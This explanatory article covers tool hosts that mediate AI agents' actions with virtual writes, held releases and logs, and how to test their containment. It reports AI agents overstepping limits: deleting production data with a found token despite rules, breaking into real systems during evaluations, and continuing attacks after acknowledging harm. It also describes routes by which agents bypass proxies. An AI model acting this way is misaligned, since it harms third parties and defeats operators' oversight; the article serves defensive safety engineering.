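# Mediated execution of AI agent tools, with virtual writes as a guard against irreversible actions

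## The tool host, the write and the directly invoked agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting as well as writing. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command line, and the model uses them over many steps, often with nobody watching each step. Some of these actions change things outside the model, such as overwriting a file, sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting a database.

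Mediated execution prevents an AI agent from accidentally changing the real world. A separate program, the tool host, receives every action the agent requests, determines how to handle it and returns a reply. If the action would change something, the host can record the change in a virtual copy and show the agent that copy from then on, leaving the real system unchanged. Developers use mediated execution in tests, so that an agent can work through a realistic task without doing damage, and in deployment, where a person may want to see a change before it takes effect. It combines techniques that predate AI agents: database transactions, layered file systems and simulated services for software testing.

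### From text to a changed record

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to turn any of it into action. That software, the harness, builds the model's prompts, offers it tools and runs the loop of calls and replies. It describes each tool in the prompt by giving the tool's name, a line on what it does and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The harness detects the call, runs the matching code and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

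A support agent at an online shop, for example, has tools to read and update tickets, issue refunds and send email. It also has a shell, a command line where it can run any program on its machine. A customer complains that the shop charged her twice for a 40-dollar lamp. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the payments through the shell and finds two charges. The model then writes a call to the refund tool, with the number of the second payment and the amount.

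Suppose first that this is a directly invoked agent, one that the shop has started with its own built-in tools and credentials. The harness has the shop's key to the payment provider and sends it with a refund request to the provider's API (the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs). The provider checks that the key is valid, which is the only check made before the money moves, then refunds the 40 dollars and returns a confirmation number. The harness passes that number to the model, whose next call might mark the ticket as resolved.

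With a mediated agent, whose calls all go through a tool host, the model writes the same call as it would with a directly invoked agent. The harness passes the call to the host, and only the host has the payment key. The host may or may not forward the request to the provider, but it always supplies the reply. The model sees only that reply, and a confirmation number the host made up can look just like a real one. This is why virtual writes can work, but it also makes them laborious, because every later reply has to agree with the invented one.

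Many harnesses reach external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling them. A company runs an MCP server to offer its tools, and the harness connects to it, requests the list of tools and sends calls in a common format. Railway, a cloud hosting company, runs such a server, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, names Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and GitHub Copilot among the programs that can connect to it. Because the format is common, a tool host can act as an MCP server and sit between the harness and the real server without anyone having to rewrite the agent or the tool.

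### Writes, external effects and the irreversible

A write is any call that may change state outside the model, including sending a message. The definition includes "may" to cover tools like the shell, where one command lists files and the next erases them. For the support agent, updating a ticket, refunding a payment and sending an email are writes, but reading a ticket is not.

An external effect is a write that other people or systems can see once it happens. The refund and the email both qualify. A change to a ticket's status normally stays inside the shop, but it is also an external effect if the ticket system automatically notifies the customer when someone closes the ticket.

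A write is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state with the means they actually have. So it depends on the surroundings as much as on the command. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus; as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* records, he got them back from Dropbox. The makers of a Swedish television show had no such luck with their finished edit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the backup system failed and the team had to recut the season from raw footage. (Whether an AI agent deleted the edit is in dispute. A newspaper's sources blamed one, and the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error.)

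Most external effects cannot be reversed from a backup, even in principle. Once a customer has read an email, the shop can only send a correction. If the agent refunds the wrong payment, the shop can charge the customer again, but she will have seen both transactions. A second real action meant to offset the first is called a compensation, and it does not fully undo the first.

### Five answers to a write

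When a write arrives, the host can answer it in one of five ways.

| Answer | What the host does | Use in a test | Use in a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | Passes the call to the real system and returns the real reply | Writes to a throwaway system that exists only for the test | Routine writes that the operator can easily undo |
| Refuse | Blocks the call and tells the agent so | Shows whether the agent accepts a limit or looks for a way round it | Stops actions that the operator never wants |
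| Fake success | Reports success, executes nothing, and leaves later reads unchanged | A cheap stand-in for short tests in which the agent never checks its work | Almost none, since people downstream would rely on work that nobody did |
| Virtualise | Records the write and reflects it in later replies, without touching the real system | Lets a long task run to its end with no real effect | Produces a set of changes that a person can review, then apply or discard |
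| Hold for release | Puts the write in a queue and tells the agent that it is pending | Shows how the agent copes with waiting | Gives a person or a rule the last word on emails, payments and deletions |

Faked success and a virtual write give the agent the same reply to its call, but the agent's next read gives different results. Suppose the host fakes the 40-dollar refund and the support agent then checks the payments again. It finds two charges and no refund, so it may issue a second refund or report a fault in the payment system. Either way, the test has measured a reaction to something that would not have happened in production. With a virtual write, the payment list shows the refund, provided the host has reflected the change in every tool that can display it.

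A host can handle different writes differently. For the support agent, it might execute a change of ticket status, virtualise edits to files, hold the email and refuse any refund above a fixed sum. Products other than tool hosts also hold changes. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project as "staged changes", lists them for the customer and, as Abdelwahab explains, applies none until the customer deploys.

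### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known accident with a directly invoked agent also happened on Railway. PocketOS makes software in which car rental companies keep their reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had the agent built into the code editor Cursor working on a routine task. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6, which by Crane's account was then the most capable model sold by the AI company Anthropic. Crane described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

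The agent was working in staging, the environment where developers test changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that grants access to an API, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it gave access to everything in his Railway account. The agent used it to send a single request, and Railway's API deleted the production volume, which held the live data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

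The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not asked for. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's after-the-fact explanation is poor evidence of what caused its action, but the agent clearly broke the rule. Crane concluded that system prompts are only advisory, and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles deletions.

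According to Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the API treated the request like any other from an automated deployment script and ran the command because the token was valid. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, and a user could cancel it in that time. Through the API, the deletion took effect at once and, so far as a customer could tell, could not be undone. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab listed narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment. He conceded that the page where customers create tokens did not make the choice obvious.

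Published accounts also differ on what PocketOS lost. Crane's post, written some 30 hours after the deletion, said that the newest usable backup was three months old and that he was rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, accordingly described the months in between as permanently lost, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover them. Both accounts fit what was known that Saturday. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirmed it. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Tom's Hardware called the recovery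 apparently complete. No outsider seems to have checked that, but Crane had already called in lawyers and had little reason to flatter Railway, so the later accounts deserve more trust, and PocketOS appears to have lost no data permanently.

A tool host would have prevented this only if it controlled access to the shell as well as to the named tools. The agent sent its request from the command line, using a token that happened to be on the disk. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools, as a place where an agent cannot go rogue. That may be true of calls that pass through the server, but this request bypassed it.

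### When the test does the damage

The usual advice to try an agent on a copy first works only if the copy is separate from the original. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) retells the account of a developer who wrote on Reddit that he had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a mirror of his files in which he could make changes safely. But 614 folders in the mirror were links to the live ones. When the agent emptied the mirror before rebuilding it, it followed the links and in 103 seconds deleted 48,218 real files along with the roughly 7,300 it was supposed to remove. The deletion also damaged the local version history that might have allowed him to restore them.

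AI companies and government testers have had the same trouble, and it has affected other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, is based on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and the models had been told in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment.

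In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's production data. The fictional target shared its name with a real web domain, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's usual check missed the overlap. In the second case, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

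Both companies assumed the network was closed, but neither had verified this, and it was not. The false statement in the prompt probably made matters worse, since a model that has read that nothing around it is real has less reason to hold back. Anthropic thought a truthful prompt might have changed how its models behaved. Nobody noticed at the time, including the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the date of its post.

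The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant. AISI had not limited where the agents could connect, and it did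 not monitor the exercise as it ran. General security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began.

Follow-up reviews that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October give little support for relying on the model itself to notice that a target is real and stop. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often acknowledged the harm to a real person and carried on. The large difference between models means the result is partly specific to Mythos 5, but a tester usually does not know in advance whether the model being tested will behave the same way.

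Existing boundaries can also fail. Earlier in July, OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, later examined the incident. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside company's evaluation probed the research group's live site and impersonated its staff, but did not reach private data. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions agents that altered a third party's database during training or evaluation.

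AISI has responded with tighter network controls and live monitoring, and says it wants to keep the realism these tests need. These aims conflict, because blocking an agent's access to a software registry prevents harm there but also keeps testers from learning what the agent would have published. A tool host could instead answer the agent's request from a simulated registry, where the agent sees its package appear but no outside machine can download it.

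## What the host must guarantee, and how to test it

A faulty tool host can look just like a sound one. Suppose a host mistakenly sends one email in a thousand to a real customer and keeps the other 999 in the outbox, the list of external effects that it holds until somebody releases or cancels them. The shop notices nothing until the customer replies. Whoever runs a host therefore has to state its guarantees precisely enough to test. Seven guarantees matter most, and each rules out a failure that could occur in the example of the support agent and its 40-dollar refund.

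| Guarantee | What must hold | A failure it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | No write reaches a real system before release | A trial refund moves 40 real dollars |
| Coherence | Later reads, through any tool, show the agent its own virtual writes | The refund tool reports success, but a payment query from the shell finds no refund, so the agent issues another |
| Isolation between runs | No run can see or change another run's virtual writes | A second test starts with the lamp already refunded, and the agent has nothing to do |
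| Complete discard | Once the operator discards a write, it can never take effect or reappear | A discarded apology stays in the outbox and goes out with the next batch |
| Exact release | The host applies what the reviewer approved, with the same arguments, once | The reviewer approves 40 dollars and the host sends 400, or sends 40 twice |
| Complete record | Every attempted write leaves an entry, including those that fail or that the host refuses | The agent tries to email the customer list to a stranger, the host blocks it, and the tester never finds out |
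| Refusal on failure | A call does not execute if the host has crashed or cannot interpret it | The host does not recognise a new command for store credit and passes it on |

The seven guarantees make a host safe to rely on but do not ensure that it is useful, since a host that refused every call would meet all of them.

### Containment as a formula

A containment test should compare the state of a shop's real systems after the agent runs with what it would have been over the same period without the agent. A before-and-after comparison is a poor test because the systems also change as customers place orders and staff close tickets.

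Let *w* be everything that happens to the real systems during a run, in order, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with the agent's calls taken out. If a customer orders a chair, the agent refunds the lamp and a clerk closes a ticket, purge(*w*) contains only the order and the closed ticket. Let *S*(*w*) be the state in which *w* leaves the real systems. Containment then means that, before any release,

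*S*(*w*) = *S*(purge(*w*)), apart from the items on a declared list *D*.

The list is necessary because even a read leaves traces. The payment provider logs the request and counts it towards the shop's rate limit, which is the number of requests the provider accepts in a given period. The operator should write the list before the run, since afterwards it is easy to excuse a leak as an expected trace. Some entries also need a maximum, because if the agent's reads use up the whole rate limit, the shop's checkout may be unable to take payments.

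The formula adapts an idea from computer security called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, treated a computer as a machine that moves from state to state as its users give commands. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands from the history never changes what the second group sees. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, expressed the deletion as a function named purge. In that version, someone performs one last action, and its output must be the same after the full history as after the purged one. For the shop, the last action might be a customer opening her inbox.

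Containment is stricter than noninterference. It compares the state of the systems rather than what people see, so it also counts a changed database field that nobody has read yet.

Release complicates the guarantee, because an approved refund lets the agent affect a customer. Rushby covered policies that let one party influence another only through a named channel. His example is a device that encrypts messages, where text from the unencrypted side may reach the network only through the encryption unit or through a bypass for the address headers. For a tool host, the channel is the reviewer's release, so an agent's write may affect the real systems only if the reviewer later releases that write. Rushby noted that what the channel's components must do is a separate problem, so a reviewer who approves everything unread would still satisfy the policy.

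### The host as a reference monitor

Noninterference is a policy that does not specify how to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an earlier report to the US Air Force, proposed an enforcement mechanism for computers shared by people with different security clearances, one of whom might be malicious and able to write programs. This mechanism, called a reference monitor, checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program may do. It must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

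All three requirements are hard for a tool host to meet. The support agent has a shell, so if the host runs on the same machine under the same user account, the agent could stop the host or edit its rules with one command. The host needs its own machine, or at least an account that the shell cannot reach, and the payment key has to stay there.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a system must check every access to every object, a rule they called complete mediation. A host that handled only the named tools would break this rule, and would have missed the PocketOS deletion. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They added that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A host that serves ten runs at once must therefore know which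 run each call belongs to, or it cannot keep them apart. They also distrusted remembered permissions. If the operator approves an email recipient at nine and withdraws the approval at ten, a host that relies on the stored approval will wrongly allow the next email to that recipient.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the host be small enough to analyse. Anderson criticised a Honeywell operating system because it suspended the hardware's memory checks while acting for a user. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse. A tool host that imitates a payment provider, a mail server and a ticket system will also be large. One remedy is to divide it into a small gate, which holds the credentials and the only route to the network, and a large simulator, which has neither and composes the replies. A bug in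 the simulator may then show the agent a wrong balance, but it cannot send an email. Anderson's plan likewise gathered the security functions into one or a few program modules.

### Decoys that count arrivals

To test containment, a tester needs real destinations where a leak would hurt nobody. These decoys might include a mailbox with an outside provider, a customer record under an invented name, a payment account the tester owns, and a web address that logs every visit. The agent, or a script that issues the same calls, sends email to the mailbox and refunds payments to the account. The tester then checks that nothing arrived before release.

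A broken mailbox would also give a count of zero, so the tester first sets the host to execute a few writes for real and checks that each message arrives. The tester then keeps counting for some time after the run, because mail servers retry failed deliveries and a leaked message can arrive late.

The same decoys work for testing discard and release. To test discard, the tester discards ten held emails, restarts the host, releases a different batch and checks that only that batch arrives. To test release, the tester approves three emails out of five and checks that only those three arrive, with their wording unchanged. It is also worth trying to disrupt the process by editing a recipient after approval or by having two reviewers approve the same refund at the same time.

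A change in the real data between review and release is harder to handle. Suppose a clerk refunds the lamp while the agent's refund is waiting. The approved call still has the same arguments, but it would now pay the customer twice. To catch this, the host must compare the real payment record with the version the reviewer saw and send the refund back for review if they differ.

Some researchers avoid outside destinations altogether. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines security events in five agent systems, directs outgoing messages to a loopback receiver, a program on the local machine that accepts messages without forwarding them. This is safer than a decoy on the internet, but it is a weaker test of a host because the receiver counts only messages sent to it and misses the dangerous leaks, which take another route.

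### Writing, then reading back

Coherence is closely related to session guarantees in database research. Large databases keep copies on several servers, and some copies lag behind, so a person who saves a change and then reads from another server may see the old version. In 1994, Terry, Demers and colleagues proposed a set of guarantees in *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*. A session is the series of reads and writes that one application performs as it runs, and the application should see a database consistent with its own actions, even if the servers hold different data. The "read your writes" guarantee means that a read reflects the changes the same session made earlier. Monotonic reads means that a later read never shows an older state than an earlier one did. In a tool host, the real payment list and the stored virtual refund are like two servers that hold different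 data, and every reply has to combine them.

Terry and colleagues dealt with copies of the same data. A host has to do more, because one refund takes a different form in each tool: a line in the payment list, a lower account balance, a note on the ticket and a row in the output of a shell command. If the host updates three of these but not the fourth, the agent may find the contradiction.

A good test generates random sequences of writes and, after each write, reads the result through every tool that could show it. Many payment providers offer a test account in which no real money moves. The tester can run the same sequence there and compare the replies field by field, leaving out timestamps and confirmation numbers, which will differ. Random sequences can catch faults that people miss because they tend to test only the sensible cases. With 20 kinds of write there are 8,000 possible sequences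 of three, and a fault may appear only when a partial refund follows a cancelled one. Once the program finds a mismatch, it can remove steps one at a time until it has the shortest sequence that still fails.

A mismatch can be a problem of coherence or of fidelity, which is how closely the host's replies match what the real system would have returned. A missing refund is a failure of coherence, while an error message in different words is a difference in fidelity. A vendor's test account may also differ from its live service, and it does not contain the shop's tickets or files, so the tester has to work out the expected answer by hand for reads that cross from one system to another.

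To check isolation, the tester creates a ticket containing a random string in one run, then searches for the string in a concurrent run and in one that starts later. Neither search should find it. Repeating the search after a discard shows whether any trace of the discarded run remains. Goguen and Meseguer's example works in the same way. If a file did not exist at the start, and a user must be unaffected by other people's commands on it, the system must keep reporting the file as nonexistent to that user, whatever the others have done.

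### Records that the agent cannot write

An undamaged final state does not show that the agent behaved well, because the agent may have attempted a forbidden action that the host refused. Only a record of attempts would reveal this. The agent's own summary is not a reliable substitute, because a model can report work it never did or omit a step that failed.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 tasks that takes its record of each run from the services the agent calls. Each run takes place in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, while imitation services such as email, calendars and customer databases run outside it. Each service keeps its own log of the requests it receives and their parameters. The benchmark's software reads the logs through a separate address and resets them between runs.

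A tester can also use such logs to check the host's record. Each request in the payment service's log should match an entry in the host's record. A request with no matching entry bypassed the host, and one that the host recorded as virtual leaked to the real service. This works only for services that keep a log and let the tester read it.

Ye and colleagues also wrote 125 rules against actions such as emailing someone the task never authorised or closing a ticket whose problem remains. If the recorded tool calls or the service logs show a violation, the task scores zero. They also had a language model judge the runs from the full transcript and the grading code, but without the service logs or the final state of the files. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that their grading system found.

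The improvement came from ordinary code that applied fixed rules to the calls, not from the logs alone. When the judge had the logs as well as the transcript, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. Twenty-seven violations are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely (a 95% interval runs from about 25% to 65%), but the judge's result with the logs is a fair reason to have a program check a host's record for known violations, rather than asking a model to read it.

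Ying and colleagues record each attempt separately from its result and link the two by a call identifier, because a planned call does not prove that anything happened. In one of their examples, an agent is asked to write to a protected file. A reader can tell whether the write took place from a result with the same identifier, but not from the model's closing message. They use five statuses: attempted, executed, failed, blocked and unknown. A tool host also needs statuses for writes that are virtual, held, released or discarded. If it labelled a virtual 40-dollar refund "executed", an accountant reading the record would wrongly conclude that the money had moved.

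Ying and colleagues do not credit the agent for the containment that the experiment provides. Testers who use a host should likewise count an attempt to send the customer list to a stranger against the agent, even if the message was never delivered. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge the main limit of any such event log, which is that it misses events outside the points their software monitors. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker can undo internally stored records of tampering, so the host should keep its log where the agent's shell cannot write.

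### Crashing the host on purpose

A host should keep a list of the calls it can handle and refuse all others, rather than guess what they mean. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended such fail-safe defaults, under which a system grants access only where a rule permits it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants permission usually blocks something legitimate, and a user soon complains, whereas a faulty rule that forbids usually lets something through, and nobody may notice. A tester can check that the host refuses unknown calls by sending misspelled tool names, unfamiliar arguments and garbled commands, and watching the decoys.

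Crashes need a separate test, in which the tester stops the host's process at chosen moments, such as before it records a call, between the record and the reply, and halfway through a release. While the host is down, the harness should report an error. Some harnesses may instead fall back on their built-in tools, and if those have working credentials, the agent's calls will bypass the host without anyone having decided to allow it.

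A crash during release can leave the host unable to tell whether an action took effect. Suppose the host sends the refund to the payment provider and crashes before recording the result. If it sends the refund again after restarting, the customer may receive 80 dollars because the provider may have accepted the first request, but if it marks the refund as done without checking, she may receive nothing because the request may never have arrived. The host should mark the outcome as unknown and query the provider, or leave the decision to a person. If the crash has erased virtual writes, the host should end the run, because the agent's next read would contradict what it has already seen.

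A host that refuses calls when it fails can lower an agent's test results. Ye and colleagues made their imitation services fail at random, with error codes and delays, in up to 60% of calls. For the three models they tried, the share of tasks passed at least once in three attempts barely changed, but the share passed on all three fell by as much as 24 percentage points. They tested service failures rather than host refusals, but an unreliable host would probably affect an agent's results in a similar way. The tester should count the host's own errors separately to avoid blaming them on the model.

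### What 300 clean writes show

Suppose a tester sends 300 writes to decoys and none leaks. If each write leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* writes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound for 300 writes is about 1%.

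For 300 clean writes, the bound is about 1%. A host that leaked 1% of its writes would still pass this test about one time in twenty. If the support agent makes 200 writes a day, the result is compatible with nearly two leaks a day. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean writes. If a write leaks during the test, the sensible response is to find the cause, fix it and restart the count from zero.

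The bound assumes that the test writes are independent and resemble those the agent will make in use. Three hundred copies of the same refund meet neither condition. Software tends to handle identical calls identically, so the other 299 add little to the first. The result also covers only the kinds of call in the sample. If 270 of the 300 writes went through the refund and email tools and 30 through the shell, the bound for the shell alone is about 10%. If none went through the shell, the test can't rule out a leak on every shell write.

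More writes of the same kinds would not close that gap. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, because normal use does not include attempts to take such a path. Test refunds, however many, would not have included the PocketOS agent's request. Hiring people to attack the host does not settle the question either. Anderson wrote that when such a team fails to break in, the system's security is unknown, and added that he knew of no team that had failed.

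A proof can cover sequences of calls that nobody has tried. Rushby's version of the unwinding theorem reduces noninterference to conditions on single steps. Two states of the shop's systems are alike if no customer could tell them apart. The theorem requires that alike states produce the same outputs for customers, that any action applied to two alike states leaves them alike, and that the states before and after an agent's call are alike. If all three conditions hold, then by induction no sequence of the agent's calls can change what a customer sees. A developer can check these conditions for one kind of call at a time, at least for a small gate.

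The proof covers only the network connections included in its model of the system, though. For the shell, it is therefore simpler to block every connection from the agent's machine except the one to the host, and to leave no working credentials on the machine's disk. A tester can then try every other kind of connection and confirm that it fails.

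## Where the host catches a tool call

A tool host can act only on the calls that reach it, so its position determines how many of the agent's actions it catches. A developer can place the host inside the harness, between the harness and the tool servers, on the network, or in the operating system. Position also determines how well the host can interpret a call. Near the model, a call is a named action with arguments, but farther from the model it becomes a web request and then a string of encrypted bytes.

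### One ticket update, step by step

Suppose the support agent has dealt with the double charge and is about to mark ticket 5121 as resolved. Its tool host is an MCP proxy, which acts as a server to the agent and a client to the real ticket server.

Before the model writes anything, the harness requests the list of tools, and the proxy merges the lists from all the servers behind it. Two servers may use the same tool name, so the proxy needs a rule for telling them apart. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes several, including one that puts the server's name first, as in `helpdesk__update_ticket`. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires in February 2027. The problem it addresses is real, since Gaikwad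 surveyed twelve MCP intermediaries in early 2026 and found no two that an operator could swap without changing client or server settings.

The proxy can also leave tools off the list. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a proxy that shows each agent only the tools its role permits, and tested it with three models on 200 tasks designed to elicit forbidden tool calls. When the models were shown every tool and an explicit list of the permitted ones, they still chose a forbidden tool in 4 to 37% of tasks. With the forbidden tools hidden, the rate was zero by construction. The main experiment required the model to call some tool, so the rates might be lower if models could decline. Hiding tools suits deployment better than testing, because a tester checking whether the agent would misuse the refund tool has to leave it on the list.

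The model now writes its call, with the ticket number and the new status, and the harness sends it to the proxy as a structured message. The proxy parses the message and checks the arguments against the tool's declared format. Arguments can be nested, so a harmful command may be several levels down. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source firewall for tool calls that extracts text from up to 32 levels and flags a call as suspicious if the firewall has to stop before extracting all the text.

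Next, the proxy identifies the caller. Uppala's agents present a signed token that states their role. A draft Agent Identity Protocol on the IETF's website goes further by having the agent sign every action with its own key and a proxy verify the signature before the call can reach a tool. The host also needs a run number to distinguish concurrent runs. A model can write any number into an argument, so the harness should supply the run number, for example through a token that is unique to each run and hidden from the model.

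The host then works out whether the call is a read or a write and chooses how to answer. In this case, its rule is to virtualise ticket changes. It also checks again that the agent's role permits the tool. Uppala's proxy repeats this check because hidden instructions, such as those in a customer's email, could lead the model to request a tool that was never on its list.

To route the call, the proxy splits the name at the first double underscore to get the server name, `helpdesk`, and the original tool name. If the name does not lead to exactly one server, Gaikwad's draft requires the proxy to reject the call. The proxy passes this call to its simulator, rather than to the real ticket server as it would for an executed call. The simulator stores the new status under the run number and composes the reply that the ticket server would have given. The proxy returns this reply with the original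 request's identifier so that the harness can match the two.

Finally, the host logs the run number, the request, the decision and the reply. AEGIS signs each log entry and includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous one, so if someone later edits an entry, the hashes no longer match. Gaikwad recommends that when a call passes through several proxies, each one add its name and the time to the message so an operator can reconstruct the path.

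### A wrapper inside the harness

AEGIS catches calls at the highest of the four places. A developer adds two lines to the agent's program to modify the libraries through which the harness receives the model's responses. When a response contains a tool call, the added code sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway and suspends the agent until the gateway allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending. A pending call goes to a human reviewer, and the agent waits up to five minutes. AEGIS works with 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. It has no virtual writes. To support them, the gateway would have to return a finished reply to the model in place of the tool's own.

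A host in this position has the most context. Errico (2026) notes in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions, that the host can read the user's original request, the conversation and any reasoning the framework exposes. So it could notice that the customer complained about one payment but the agent is about to refund a third one. It can also cover the shell and other built-in tools if the developer has wrapped the code that runs them.

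Once a tool starts another program, however, the wrapper can't monitor what that program does. If the agent runs `python3 fix.py` in the shell, the host receives only that command, but the code that issues the refund may be inside the file. Yuan and colleagues say that AEGIS does not defend against calls made outside the client it has modified. The wrapper also needs maintenance, because a framework update or a new tool can let calls bypass it.

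In its developers' tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled an attack. The 48 attacks used documented techniques, which a system based on fixed patterns should catch, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle new attacks.

### A proxy that speaks MCP

MCP-Injector intercepts calls one step further from the model. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built it to test how agents handle broken tools. For each call, it reads the tool name, arguments and context, decides whether to introduce a fault, and records what it did. It can return an error without contacting the real server, delay or drop the call, or forward it and alter the reply. Neither the agent nor the tools need to be modified. A tool host in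 the same place could return an invented success as easily as an invented error, but it would also have to keep a record of the write.

The replies strongly affect how well agents perform. With faults switched on, the average task score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of ten, and agents in the case studies tended to retry calls that could never succeed.

Iannillo and colleagues also checked whether the proxy affected the agent. They compared 450 runs without it to 450 in which it passed everything through unchanged, using two models and three harnesses. After correcting for 18 comparisons, they found no significant difference in the scores. In one combination of model and harness, all three scores were 0.27 to 0.45 points lower with the proxy, and they acknowledged that it may have had a small effect there. This is good evidence that a proxy can relay tool calls without affecting the agent much,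 at least on tasks that these agents nearly always complete.

An MCP proxy is easy to install because the developer only has to change the server address in the harness's settings. It receives each tool's description, arguments and reply in a known format, but it doesn't receive the conversation unless the harness sends that too. According to Errico, the proxy misses direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands, among other actions. These include most of what a coding agent does with its built-in tools.

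A company with many agents can run one central proxy for all of them or a separate proxy beside each. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a central proxy is easier to operate and audit, but it is a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck. The guide also describes a mixed setup in which a proxy beside each agent runs local checks and passes calls to a central one.

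### A proxy on the network

A network proxy catches web requests after they leave the program that made them. Microsoft's *How to test agent skills without hitting real APIs* (2026) shows how to do this with Dev Proxy, which intercepts requests and answers them on the developer's own machine. Skills are files that tell an agent how to do a particular job. The developer writes a short configuration with the service's real address, sample data and the actions the service supports. The guide's example supports listing products and reading, changing or deleting one. The sample data resets on every run.

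Microsoft's main argument for this design is that the skill keeps the service's real address. Developers often test against a mock server on their own machine, which requires changing the address in the skill file to a local one. That file is part of the model's prompt, so the model would be tested on different text from what users get. The argument is sound in principle, although the guide does not measure how much a changed address affects an agent. The guide also argues for simulation on cost, since testing 50 scenarios with three models and five repetitions takes at least 750 calls to the service in each session.

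Encryption makes installation harder. A proxy that passes encrypted traffic through without decrypting it can read little more than each connection's destination. Gaikwad explains that to read the requests, the proxy has to end the agent's encrypted connection and open another to the real service. It must present a certificate for the service's domain, and the agent's machine must trust whoever issued that certificate. The operator therefore has to route the traffic through the proxy and change which certificates the machine trusts. Some programs will still refuse to connect because they keep their own list of trusted certificates.

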